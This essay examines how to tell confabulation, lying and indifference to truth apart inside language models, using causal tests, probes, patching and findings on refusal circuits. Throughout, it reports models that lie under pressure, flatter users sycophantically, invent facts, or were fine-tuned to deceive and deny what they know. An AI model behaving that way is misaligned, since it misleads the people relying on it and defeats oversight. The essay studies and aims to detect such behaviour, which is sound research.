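# Ignorance, Known Falsehood and Indifference to Truth as Distinct Computations in Language Models

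## Three ways a language model can say something false

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one word or word-piece at a time. After training on a very large body of writing, it can hold a conversation, write software and answer factual questions, mostly correctly. When an answer is false, the wording gives little clue to how the network produced it. For example, the capital of Australia is Canberra, but a model could write "The capital of Australia is Sydney" in at least four situations.

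A small model that never learned the capital of Australia might answer "Sydney" because it is the best-known Australian city. Another model answers "Canberra" when asked plainly, but "Sydney" when given the prompt "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used this prompt to study lying in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same model might also agree with a user who is certain that the capital is Sydney. Finally, a model whose training rewarded it for sounding confident and helpful might say "Sydney" through a process that would have run the same way whatever the model had stored about Canberra.

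The usual names for these are confabulation, lying, sycophancy and indifference to truth. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. It differs from the rest because it describes the occasion for saying something false without specifying what happens in the network. A model that agrees with a user that Sydney is Australia's capital may have had no stored answer and repeated the user's, may have had "Canberra" stored and said otherwise, or may have agreed without the stored answer making any difference. The four situations therefore have three candidate explanations.

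"Hallucination", the usual word, is looser than any of these terms. It covers any unintended false output, including confabulation but also the error of a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital because it has seen the two words together so often that the association overrides the right answer. Some researchers stretch the word further. *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Owain Evans and colleagues, distinguished dishonesty, where an answer departs from what the model "believes", from untruth, where the answer is wrong whatever the model believes. *HACK* (2025) adopts that distinction and studies "dishonest" hallucinations, meaning answers that do not match the model's internal knowledge, so the word now covers errors made despite knowledge as well as errors made from ignorance.

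### Where the categories come from

Confabulation is a term from neurology. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces it to Sergei Korsakoff's descriptions of patients with amnesia. In 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished a spontaneous, dreamlike kind from a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which the patient seems to make something up to cover a gap in memory. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who has frontal brain damage. He correctly says that he is married with four children, but he says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he says that they are adopted, which is also false. Henry does not intend to deceive anyone, but he has no reliable memory to draw on and fills the gap with something plausible.

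Henry's errors concern his own life, whereas the capital of Australia is general knowledge. The nearest clinical parallel is a patient known as AB, who also confabulated about general facts (semantic memory), according to *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes patients who confabulate as feeling strongly that they are right and resisting correction, and Henry defended his first error with a second. A chat model often gives way at once, which limits the analogy. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, reproduces an exchange in which a commercial model gave the current time in Tokyo to the minute, then apologised and withdrew it when the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock.

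Most clinical definitions treat confabulation as a false memory without deceptive intent. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, objects that a confabulation can be true. A patient with no access to the facts of his own life might happen to give his correct age when asked. On Bernecker's account, this is still a confabulation because what the patient seems to remember does not depend in the right way on any stored representation of the past. If the representation had been different, the report would not have changed with it. This definition suits machines better than the standard one because it refers to a mechanism and does not require a feeling of rightness. It also implies that a model with nothing stored about Australia's capital confabulates just as much when it guesses "Canberra" as when it guesses "Sydney".

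The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. The statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing he is somewhere else, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied even though his statement was true. Similarly, a model that had stored "Sydney" as Australia's capital and answered "Canberra" when told to lie would have lied while giving the right answer. *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers no longer think lying requires an intention to deceive.

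The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* describes a way of speaking that fits neither category. In his example, Ludwig Wittgenstein visits a friend in hospital after she has had her tonsils out. She says she feels like a dog that has been run over, and he replies in disgust that she does not know what such a dog feels like. Her fault, in Wittgenstein's eyes, was that she chose the description without regard to its accuracy. Frankfurt argues that this was not lying, because she did not think she knew the truth and then contradict it: "It is impossible for someone to lie unless he thinks he knows the truth." An honest speaker consults his beliefs to report them, and a liar consults his to contradict them, but a bullshitter either ignores his beliefs or consults them only so far as they help him get away with what he says. Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares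 it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy and is defective only in how it was made.

Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this attitude "alethic indifference", meaning indifference to truth. To apply to a machine, the idea must not depend on psychology, and DeVilling tries to supply such a version. A base model has learned only to predict the next word. Post-training, which includes training on human preferences, turns it into a chat model. DeVilling argues that the human raters reward fluency and confidence, so truth has no influence on what the model learns to say. This is too strong, because a rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will mark down the answer "Sydney". The argument is more convincing for questions that raters cannot check, and it does not depend on the model wanting anything, because it places the indifference in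 the training procedure. Whether "bullshit" is the right word for a machine's output is disputed.

The categories overlap. Frankfurt says that people cannot avoid bullshit when circumstances require them to talk about things they do not know, and a model that has to respond without a stored answer is in that situation. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also counts sycophancy as a form of bullshit. The difference that matters for the network is that in confabulation there is no stored answer for the statement to depend on, while in indifference there may well be one, but the model produces the same statement regardless.

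### Defining a model's lie without assuming a mind

To study lies in a language model, researchers need a definition of lying that does not depend on whether machines have beliefs. They usually treat whatever the model says consistently, when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, as its belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition in a test of about 1,500 examples. For each factual proposition, the model answers a neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions it also answers two indirect questions on related details. If the answers agree, the benchmark records them as the model's belief, B. If they do not, the model has "no belief" on the matter and cannot lie about it. A separate prompt then pressures the model to say something false, for example by asking for a press statement in which the falsehood would be convenient. A second language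 model extracts the statement, S, and the benchmark scores a lie if S contradicts B. Evasive answers do not count as lies.

If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital every time someone asks neutrally, but names Sydney in a brochure for a Sydney tour operator, it has lied, whereas a model that says "Sydney" every time is wrong but honest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60). Larger models knew more but also contradicted themselves more under pressure. The automated labels were imperfect, agreeing with hand labels 86.4% of the time. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

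This definition leaves much open, including whether a lie requires intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues give the traditional definition, which includes that intent, but they build it into their scenarios and do not check for it in the model. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) drop the requirement in *Did you lie?* and say that they use "lie" more broadly than in everyday speech.

Even when a model's false statement contradicts its belief, the statement may be only a reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale from the study of animals, which runs from an opossum playing dead by instinct to a poker player bluffing to influence what an opponent thinks. The paper places near the opossum's end a model that researchers had fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user was called Alice. This model has learned to respond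 to the name with wrong answers, and it probably isn't trying to influence what Alice believes.

It also matters when the model holds the belief. Smith and colleagues found that some prompts seem to change what a model holds true, so a statement that contradicts its neutral answer may be sincere in the new context. Role-play raises a similar doubt, and so does sycophancy. A user who insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney is supplying evidence, however poor, and the model may no longer believe the "Canberra" it gave in an earlier conversation. For this reason, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that offer "new evidence" from their test. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know it is lying in the same context where it lies, while some earlier work accepted a contradictory belief from any context. It is also not always clear that a model trained to lie holds the belief its trainers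 assign to it.

The most serious problem with using this definition to distinguish lies from indifference is that it compares two outputs but ignores how the model produced them. A model might write marketing copy about Australia without using what it has stored about the country. Some of that copy will contradict the model's neutral answers, and the test will count each contradiction as a lie. Distinguishing this model from one that retrieves "Canberra" and then avoids saying it requires examining their internal computations.

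### Tools for looking inside

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The network represents each word or word-piece (a token) as a long list of numbers, and it updates that list through a stack of layers. Huan and colleagues write the update as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$. Each layer adds two things to what was there before: $a$, the output of its attention heads, and $m$, the output of a block called an MLP that works on each token separately. The running total is the residual stream. Attention heads are small units that move information between tokens, for instance from "Australia" to the position where the answer will appear; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 of them. The numbers at any point in a given run are the activations.

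Activations are lists of numbers, so each is a point in a space of many dimensions. Some properties vary along a straight line in that space, called a direction. One way to find a direction is to run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they instruct it to lie or to be honest, and average the difference in activations. Another is to train a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from the activations. Researchers often report a detector's quality as its AUROC. For a probe that detects false statements, this is the chance that it scores a random false statement above a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

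Other tools change the network's activity while it runs. Ablation removes a component, often by setting its output to zero. Patching replaces a component's activity with its activity from another run. For example, one could record a head's activity while the model answers the plain question about Australia, insert it into the run with "Tell a lie", and see whether the model answers "Canberra" again. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream to push the model toward or away from the property associated with that direction. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used directions found by probes for both measurement and steering.

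A probe can show that a model's activations contain the correct answer, but testing whether the model used that answer requires an intervention. Suppose a probe finds "Canberra" in the activations of a model that has just said "Sydney". The model may have used the stored answer, if only to avoid it, or it may have retrieved "Canberra" when it processed the word "Australia" without using it in any later computation. The probe gives the same reading in both cases. In most interpretability work this is a caution about method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats it when describing the many kinds of information that early probing studies found in activations. The caution matters more here because whether the model used the stored answer is what distinguishes a lie from indifference.

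Experiments also show the gap. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), experimenters disturbed a model's activations at one sentence in a short list, then asked the model which sentence it was. A probe could recover the location even when the model answered wrongly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a test that removed some of the features, or component patterns, that a probe relies on. Removing features that the model also used flipped its output far more often than removing an equal number that only the probe used. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted by ordinary least squares, the simplest method, could decode a quantity from a toy transformer even though interventions along the probes' directions failed. Choosing the fit by how well interventions worked largely fixed this.

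Interventions can also mislead. Huan and colleagues warn that a model under this kind of control may refuse to answer or produce gibberish, so a model that stops saying "Sydney" after an ablation may be broken rather than honest. An intervention is informative when the output changes in the way a particular account predicts and the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same.

Researchers can use these tools to investigate whether guessing, lying and indifferent talk are three computations or one computation failing in three ways, which the sentence about Sydney cannot settle. A model may have a single honesty mechanism that makes what it says follow what it has stored. If so, the model would guess when it had nothing stored, an instruction to lie might override the mechanism, and training for approval might disconnect it. Alternatively, guessing, lying and indifferent talk may each depend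 on a separate mechanism and have only the false sentence in common.

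## Three tests that separate the cases

To test whether guessing, lying and indifferent talk share a mechanism, researchers need a description of each that an experiment could contradict. A causal model with four parts is enough. B is the stored answer, which for most models asked about the capital of Australia is "Canberra". A is the pressure towards a particular output, such as an instruction to lie, a goal of selling tours or the user's opinion. O is the output. F is a falsity signal, internal activity that differs depending on whether the model treats the statement it is making as false. F should be on when that statement contradicts B and off when it agrees.

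The output may depend on any of the other three:

$$O = f(A, B, F)$$

The function $f$ is the rule the network follows. Two models can have the same stored answer, face the same pressure and write the same false sentence while following different rules. F always depends on B, but O need not depend on F. A network could register that "Sydney" is wrong but have no connection that lets this affect what it writes.

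### What each test measures

In the recovery test, an experimenter looks for B, either by asking the model neutral questions or by reading its activations. In the falsity test, the experimenter checks whether F is on while the model makes the false statement. In the flip test, the experimenter changes B, leaves A alone, and sees whether O changes and in which direction. For the sentence about Sydney, the result of the flip test is a difference between two probabilities:

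$$D = P(O=\text{Sydney} \mid do(B=\text{Sydney}), A) - P(O=\text{Sydney} \mid do(B=\text{Canberra}), A)$$

Here $do$ means that the experimenter sets B directly. D measures how much the model's output depends on its belief. It is +1 if the model always gives its stored answer, 0 if the stored answer makes no difference to the output, and negative if the model avoids its stored answer.

| Case | Recovery test: can an experimenter find B? | Falsity test: is F on during the false statement? | Flip test: what happens to O when B changes? |
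|---|---|---|---|
| Honest speech | Yes | No; an honest mistake matches a wrong B | O follows B (D near +1) |
| Lie | Yes | Yes | O moves away from B (D below 0) |
| Indifference | Usually | On or off, with no effect on O | O stays the same (D near 0) |
| Confabulation | No stable B | No; there is nothing to contradict | There is no B to change |

The flip test cannot be applied to confabulation because the model has no answer to flip, but an experimenter could plant one. If the model then gives the planted answer, it had an honest rule and lacked the information. If its response doesn't change, it would have been indifferent to the truth even with the information.

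### Running the tests on a real network

For the recovery test, Cooney and colleagues sort the possible evidence for a belief into behaviour, internal activity and the way the belief got into the model. Behaviour includes more than direct answers, and it can reveal a B that those answers contradict. They trained a model to treat its user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about being pleased with a trip to the bakery, the model used the feminine forms, but it said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly.

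Most models trained to deceive lack evidence of this quality. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of them and found little sign that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The models' false answers may be reflexes. Searching for B can also change it. Starting the model's reply with part of the answer may do this, though starting it with "The answer is" probably does not. Even with better technique, the test would remain circular, because showing that a model holds a belief it denies is itself a form of lie detection. Experimenters can therefore certify only lies that leave a trace in some setting, and any other lie would look like ignorance.

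The falsity test depends on a probe that detects falsity itself and not something that happens to accompany it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe re-examining probes that seemed to separate true statements from false ones. The original examples contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. On a set of common facts, adding sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" cut accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had not found truth. F could fail in the same way, particularly if its training examples were all lies of one type.

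The flip test requires changing only B. One way is to add a new fact to the prompt, for example that Australia moved its capital to Sydney last year. Cooney and colleagues think this works better for plausible facts than for implausible ones, which a model may not fully adopt. The other way is patching, also called an interchange intervention. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. If it does, the output should change as the algorithm predicts.

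Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, so a run on the question "What is the capital of New South Wales?" could supply the replacement activations. The patch has to go in after the network has retrieved the answer and before it has selected an output. If it goes in too early, it changes which place the model is answering about, and if it goes in too late, it overwrites the output, so O will change under any rule. As a control, the same patch should turn "Canberra" into "Sydney" when nobody is pressing the model. If it does, but doesn't change the answer under pressure, the result is evidence of indifference. If it fails on the plain question too, the patch probably missed B.

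The flip test resembles a condition that Herrmann and Levinstein call "use". They argue that an internal representation counts as belief-like only if it is reasonably accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model uses it in deciding what to output. They also explain why a change in the output is not enough to identify the rule. A truth-teller and a deceiver both do better with more true beliefs but use them differently, so the direction of the change matters.

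Under their condition, if a model never used its stored answer about Australia in any setting, that answer would not count as a belief, and the model would have no belief to be indifferent to. Indifference under pressure therefore makes sense only in a model that uses the same stored answer elsewhere, for instance when someone asks a plain question.

### Flipping the capital of Australia

Suppose that B is "Canberra", and a user writes that the capital is surely Sydney and asks the model to name it. The experimenter then sets B to "Sydney" and leaves the user's message as it was. Four simple rules give these outputs:

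| Rule | O when B is Canberra | O when B is Sydney | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say B | Canberra | Sydney | +1 |
| Say anything but B | Sydney, or some other wrong city | Any city except Sydney | Below 0 |
| Say what the user says | Sydney | Sydney | 0 |
| Say what sounds likely | Sydney | Sydney | 0 |

The flip makes an honest model say something false under "say B", and it may make a lying model say something true under "say anything but B", because "Canberra" is now an allowed answer. How far D falls below zero depends on how the model chooses among the other answers. When B is Canberra, D is −0.5 if the model picks "Sydney" or "Melbourne" with equal probability, and −1 only if it always picks "Sydney".

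The last two rules give the same result here, but they differ if we change A so that the user insists on Melbourne. A model that repeats the user's answer will then output "Melbourne", while one that gives the likeliest-sounding answer will still output "Sydney".

Confabulation and indifference are also close because both can come from following the rule "say what sounds likely." A model that follows this rule confabulates if it has nothing stored about Australia and is indifferent if it has "Canberra" stored. The sentence and the rule are the same in both cases, so only the recovery test can tell them apart.

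This rule is also the hardest to isolate in a language model. A network stores the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital partly by making "Canberra" a likely continuation of "The capital of Australia is". A patch that changes B may therefore also change what sounds likely, and the test would then misclassify the indifferent model as honest. The flip test works only to the extent that fact retrieval and word familiarity depend on separate processes, which experimenters have to establish case by case.

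### The ambiguous place of sycophancy

The falsity test and the flip test classify "say what the user says" differently. When B is "Canberra" and the model writes "Sydney", F may well be on, because the network can compare the statement with B whether or not the comparison affects anything. If F is on, the statement is a lie by the falsity test, since the model has the answer, contradicts it and registers the contradiction. If we then set B to "Sydney", F goes off but O doesn't change. The falsity signal has no effect on what the model writes, so the model is indifferent by the flip test.

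Researchers have classified sycophancy both as lying and as bullshit. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) calls it "sycophantic lying". The dataset it uses starts with science and mathematics questions that the model answers without any context, which establishes B. The researchers then repeat each question, adding the answer the user prefers and a biography of the user, such as a claim to hold a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley. If the model switches to the user's answer, they count the switch as a lie. *Machine Bullshit* treats sycophancy as a form of bullshit. Both labels can apply to the same sentence, because showing that O contradicts B does not establish what O would have been if B were different.

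Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) provides evidence that F is on in such cases. Comparing two kinds of agreement partly substitutes for the flip test and needs no patching. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues distinguish a model's agreement with a user's false claim (18 − 12 = 5) from its agreement with a correct one (18 − 12 = 6), using only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. A model that purely copied the user would agree through the same mechanism in both cases, and only F would differ. If separate components produced the two kinds of agreement, pure copying would be the wrong description.

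Real sycophancy is also a matter of degree, since most models resist some false claims. Suppose the user insists on Sydney, and the model always agrees when B is "Sydney" but agrees only 60% of the time when B is "Canberra". D is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The stored answer still has some influence, but the user's opinion also affects the reply. Calling this model honest or indifferent would leave out how much influence the stored answer has, which D measures.

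On another view, the user's claim has changed B, so a model that agrees with the user is neither lying nor indifferent. This view adds an arrow from A to B in the causal model. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend a version of it in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They found that models also revise their answers in response to claims from outside sources, and do so more when the claims appear better supported. They also found that models defer to users even when no user's approval is at stake. On this view, the fault is in how much weight the model gives a bare assertion.

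To check for this, an experimenter has to run the recovery test inside the conversation, after the user's claim. The experimenter could ask which city the Australian parliament sits in. The answer "Canberra" would suggest that B had survived the claim. "Sydney" would be harder to interpret, because the model might be deferring again on the related question, and reading B from the activations would then be the better guide. A flip also has to come after the user's claim, because otherwise the claim may change B back.

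### One statement or a rule

We can identify a lie from a single statement if we know what the model has stored, what it wrote and, on a stricter definition, whether it registered the contradiction. A single pair of B and O is not enough to identify indifference, which is a property of the rule the model follows and depends on what it would have written if B had been different. If the user had said "Canberra" and the model had agreed, the statement would be true and would match B, but a model following the rule "say what the user says" would have written it whatever it had stored.

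Frankfurt describes people in nearly the same way. For most people, the falsity of a statement is some reason not to make it, though often a weak one. For someone who loves lying, it is a reason to make the statement, and for the bullshitter it is no reason either way. These three attitudes correspond to a D above zero, below zero and at zero. Frankfurt also says that a lie has "a sharp focus". It puts one falsehood at one point in a system of beliefs, and the truths around that point constrain it. Bullshitting one's way through something is a broader programme, in which the speaker is ready to fake the context as well.

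An index of indifference therefore has to cover many statements. *Machine Bullshit*'s Bullshit Index does this by correlating a model's claims with its beliefs. But a correlation is weaker evidence than a flip. Users are often right, so a model that copied them would usually say what it believed, and its claims would correlate with its beliefs without depending on them.

### Liars who do not care about the truth

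Many ordinary lies also involve indifference to the truth, although the table makes the two look like alternatives. Stokke and Fallis point out that Frankfurt later accepted this overlap. He wrote that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, and that they are also lying when they happen to know an unwelcome truth about the product.

The rule "say anything but B" describes a rare sort of liar, one for whom falsity is part of the aim. Augustine kept the name "real lie" for a lie told purely for the pleasure of deceiving, and Stokke and Fallis give the example of children who send a stranger the wrong way to the library for fun. Most liars want the listener to believe some particular thing, and its falsity is incidental. A prompt such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" makes falsity itself the aim, so the lie that is cleanest to study in a laboratory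 is one that people seldom tell. A model that writes "Sydney" to please a tour operator is closer to the everyday liar, and changing its B might not change its output.

Stokke and Fallis discuss two such liars. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella for his trip to Chicago, so she tells him it always rains there at that time of year, which she believes to be false. Jerry would rather watch television than go to Ben's for dinner, so he says he is dining with his mother. Stokke and Fallis suggest that a speaker is not guided by the truth if she would say the same thing for the same reasons whether she believed it or not. Louise arguably fits this description, since she would talk about the rain to sell the umbrella in either case. Jerry does not, since if he really were dining with his mother, he would say so because it was true.

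On their tentative proposal, Louise is both lying and bullshitting, while Jerry is only lying. Their 2017 account counted neither as a bullshitter, because both want to settle a particular question with an answer they believe to be false. A third view is that nearly all ordinary liars are bullshitters, since they care about something other than the truth.

If an experimenter could flip Jerry's belief about his evening, he would still say that he was dining with his mother. D would be zero, and the flip test, applied to his words alone, would wrongly classify him as indifferent. To separate him from Louise, the experimenter would also have to look at the route to the output. Jerry's sentence would come from B when it was true and from the wish to avoid dinner when it was false, while Louise's would come from the sale both times. In a network, this means checking whether different components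 produce the answer when B changes, even if the answer stays the same.

Frankfurt's point about focus suggests applying the flip test to the surrounding text too. A liar protecting one falsehood has to adjust the claims around it. A lying model whose brochure calls Sydney the capital might leave out Parliament House, which is in Canberra, but might include it if B became "Sydney". An indifferent model would have no reason to make that adjustment. So the flip test might show no dependence on B in the sentence about the capital but some in the rest of the brochure.

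### Bullshitters who do care about the truth

Other philosophers dispute that bullshit requires indifference. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, recounts an example by the philosopher Thomas Carson. A politician who opposes abortion has to say whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who support Roe v. Wade, the ruling that established a right to abortion in the United States. She does not want to lose voters who favour that right, so she talks about the Court's importance and the need for outstanding judges. Her answer looks like bullshit, even though she is careful to say nothing false.

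The 2017 account by Stokke and Fallis was partly a reply to cases like this. On their account, a speaker bullshits relative to a question when she offers an answer to it without caring whether her evidence suggests that the answer is true or false. The politician cares whether her sentences are true but not whether they answer the question. Meibauer replies that the politician is not bullshitting, because she is not indifferent to truth. Briciu suspects that some of these disputes will remain unresolved because philosophers have different intuitions about the examples.

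The causal model shows that the experimenter must choose which belief to flip, though it does not settle what the word means. If the politician would have evaded the question whatever she thought of the ruling, her answer does not depend on that view, although each sentence in it depends on what she believes about the Court. If she would have answered plainly had her view been popular, the evasion depends on B. The same choice arises for a model that answers a question about a product's faults by listing virtues the product really has.

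In one of Cova's examples, a restaurant serves fish and potatoes as a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". The description is bullshit, but whoever wrote it paid close attention to the dish. They would have changed the name if the fish had been venison, so the flip test does not classify this as indifference. Cova concludes that bullshit is better defined by its product, as something that seems interesting but turns out on inspection not to be.

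Cova also describes a student who gives the interpretation the teacher wants without caring whether it is correct, which is very nearly "say what the user says". The 2017 account implies that the student is bullshitting, and Cova finds that strange. He may be right about the word, but whatever we call it, the student's answer did not depend on what the student believed. For language models, it is safer to ask about indifference to truth than about bullshit.

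### An early version of the problem

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, took up the question of why a probe sometimes gives a better answer than the model it reads. In their example, a language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 as the answer to "Is Sting a police officer?", while a linear probe on its activations rates that answer as incorrect with a probability of 0.9. Some earlier researchers had taken such mismatches as a sign that models lie. Liu and colleagues proposed three explanations:

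- **Confabulation:** the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They kept the quotation marks and made no claim about intent.
- **Heterogeneity:** the model and the probe are each better on different questions.

In tests on two base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, probes were more accurate than the models' own answers on general yes-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK). The probes' advantage ranged from 0.7 percentage points for GPT-J on BoolQ to 20.6 for GPT-J on CREAK. Much of it came from better calibration, meaning that the probes' confidence more closely matched how often they were right. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model and probe were rarely both confident in opposite answers. A suitably weighted average of the two raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ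 to 90.5%, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone and 84.1% for the model alone, so each had information that the other lacked.

Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and it also produced many probe errors. The models answered its true-or-false claims correctly about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per experiment and thought a better one might well change the CREAK results. Those cases are therefore weak evidence that the models knew the answers and said otherwise.

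The probes also may not have been reading B. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may compute an answer that the model never computed. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT2-XL similar training, the model beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, although the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Some of the probes' advantage probably came from their training.

The study attempted the recovery test and compared the result with O. It did not flip B, so its "deception" category would contain both lies and indifferent statements. Liu and colleagues attributed most disagreements to "different prediction pathways", meaning that the model's answer and the probe's answer come from partly separate processes. That description would also fit a model whose output bypasses what it has stored. But the two models gave few clear examples of either, because most disagreements arose where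 the model or the probe was uncertain.

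## What happens inside a model that does not know the answer

When a model has no stored answer, the recovery test finds nothing stable and the flip test has nothing to change. The model must still produce a next word, and some process determines whether that word is "Sydney", "Melbourne" or the start of an apology for not knowing. Researchers have traced successful recall in some detail, so it is easiest to start there and then see which steps change when the fact is missing.

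### How a model recalls a fact

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) describes recall in three steps, following Geva et al. (2023). Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The early layers add facts about the country to the activations at the subject, "Australia". Attention heads in the middle layers then carry this information to the last word of the prompt, "is", where the model predicts the next word. The upper layers extract the requested attribute, the capital, which makes "Canberra" the most likely next word.

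*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found much the same route in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. A name often takes up several tokens, and early attention heads merged these into the last one. Later heads moved the relevant attribute from there to the end of the prompt. The researchers located these heads by patching activations from familiar names into runs on unfamiliar ones and checking which patches moved the prediction towards the familiar name's answer.

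Suppose a model is given the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", an example from Cheang and colleagues, and has learned nothing about anyone of that name. The early layers add little information about the name, so attention has little to carry forward. But the rest of the prompt still calls for a city, and the upper layers can supply a likely one, such as "Portland". The model is then following the rule "say what sounds likely", and nothing in the three steps would make it stop. If a model instead says it does not know, some other part of the network must have detected that recall would fail.

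### Recognising a name

Ferrando and colleagues looked for that detector with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is active on only some inputs and often corresponds to something a person can recognise. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they searched for latents that were active almost only on one of the two groups.

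In Gemma 2 2B, the smaller of the two models studied, one latent responded to names the model could recall facts about and another to names it could not, whether the name belonged to a player or a song. The second was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", all slight alterations of famous names. The separation was clearest from about the ninth layer onwards. Two of the heads that extract attributes are in layers 18 and 20, so the model has registered whether it recognises the name well before those heads run.

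Steering showed that this signal can control whether a chat model answers. The researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which already declined some of them. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse nearly all of them, and in one example it made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction lowered refusals slightly and led the model to invent details about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

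These pushes were about twice the size of the residual stream, so they are better evidence of what the direction can do than of what it does in ordinary use. Ferrando and colleagues got better evidence about ordinary use by editing the weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, so they had evidently depended on that direction.

The signal also affects recall. The attribute-extracting heads normally attend more to familiar names than to unfamiliar ones. Adding the unknown-name direction at a familiar name reduced this attention, and adding the known-name direction increased it. So the unknown-name direction both makes a refusal more likely and weakens the mechanism that retrieves facts about the name.

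Ferrando and colleagues found these latents with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Post-training seems to have connected this existing signal to declining, but the connection is inconsistent. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew a name, even for unknown names, and steering changed that answer only slightly.

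### Refusal as the default

Researchers have traced the decision further in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model from Anthropic. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a chat, the model continues with "Pickleball". Michael Batkin is not a known athlete, and the sentence just needs a sport to complete it. When a user asks in a chat which sport he plays, the model's reply contains an apology and a statement that it can find no record of him.

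During that chat, some of the model's features (units much like the latents in Gemma) push it towards naming a sport. Another group, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", pushes more strongly towards the apology. The "can't answer" features are on by default because the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant is enough to activate them, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

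On this account, the model declines to answer unless there is a positive sign of recognition. Interventions mostly support the account. Boosting the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin makes the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them during the question about Jordan sometimes produces words such as "Hypothetical". But boosting the "unknown name" features is not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

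### A familiar name with a missing fact

A model can recognize a name but lack the fact needed to answer a question about it. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Asked the same about a less well-known researcher, it declines. Several "known entity" and "known answer" features are active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibit the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these "known entity" and "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

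The invented title sounded confident because recognising Karpathy's name switched off the refusal, and once the model was committed to answering, it used what it had stored about him, such as his field, to make the title plausible. A model that had learned a great deal about Australia but not its capital would be in the same position, and might be more likely to invent an answer about Australia than about a country it had never come across.

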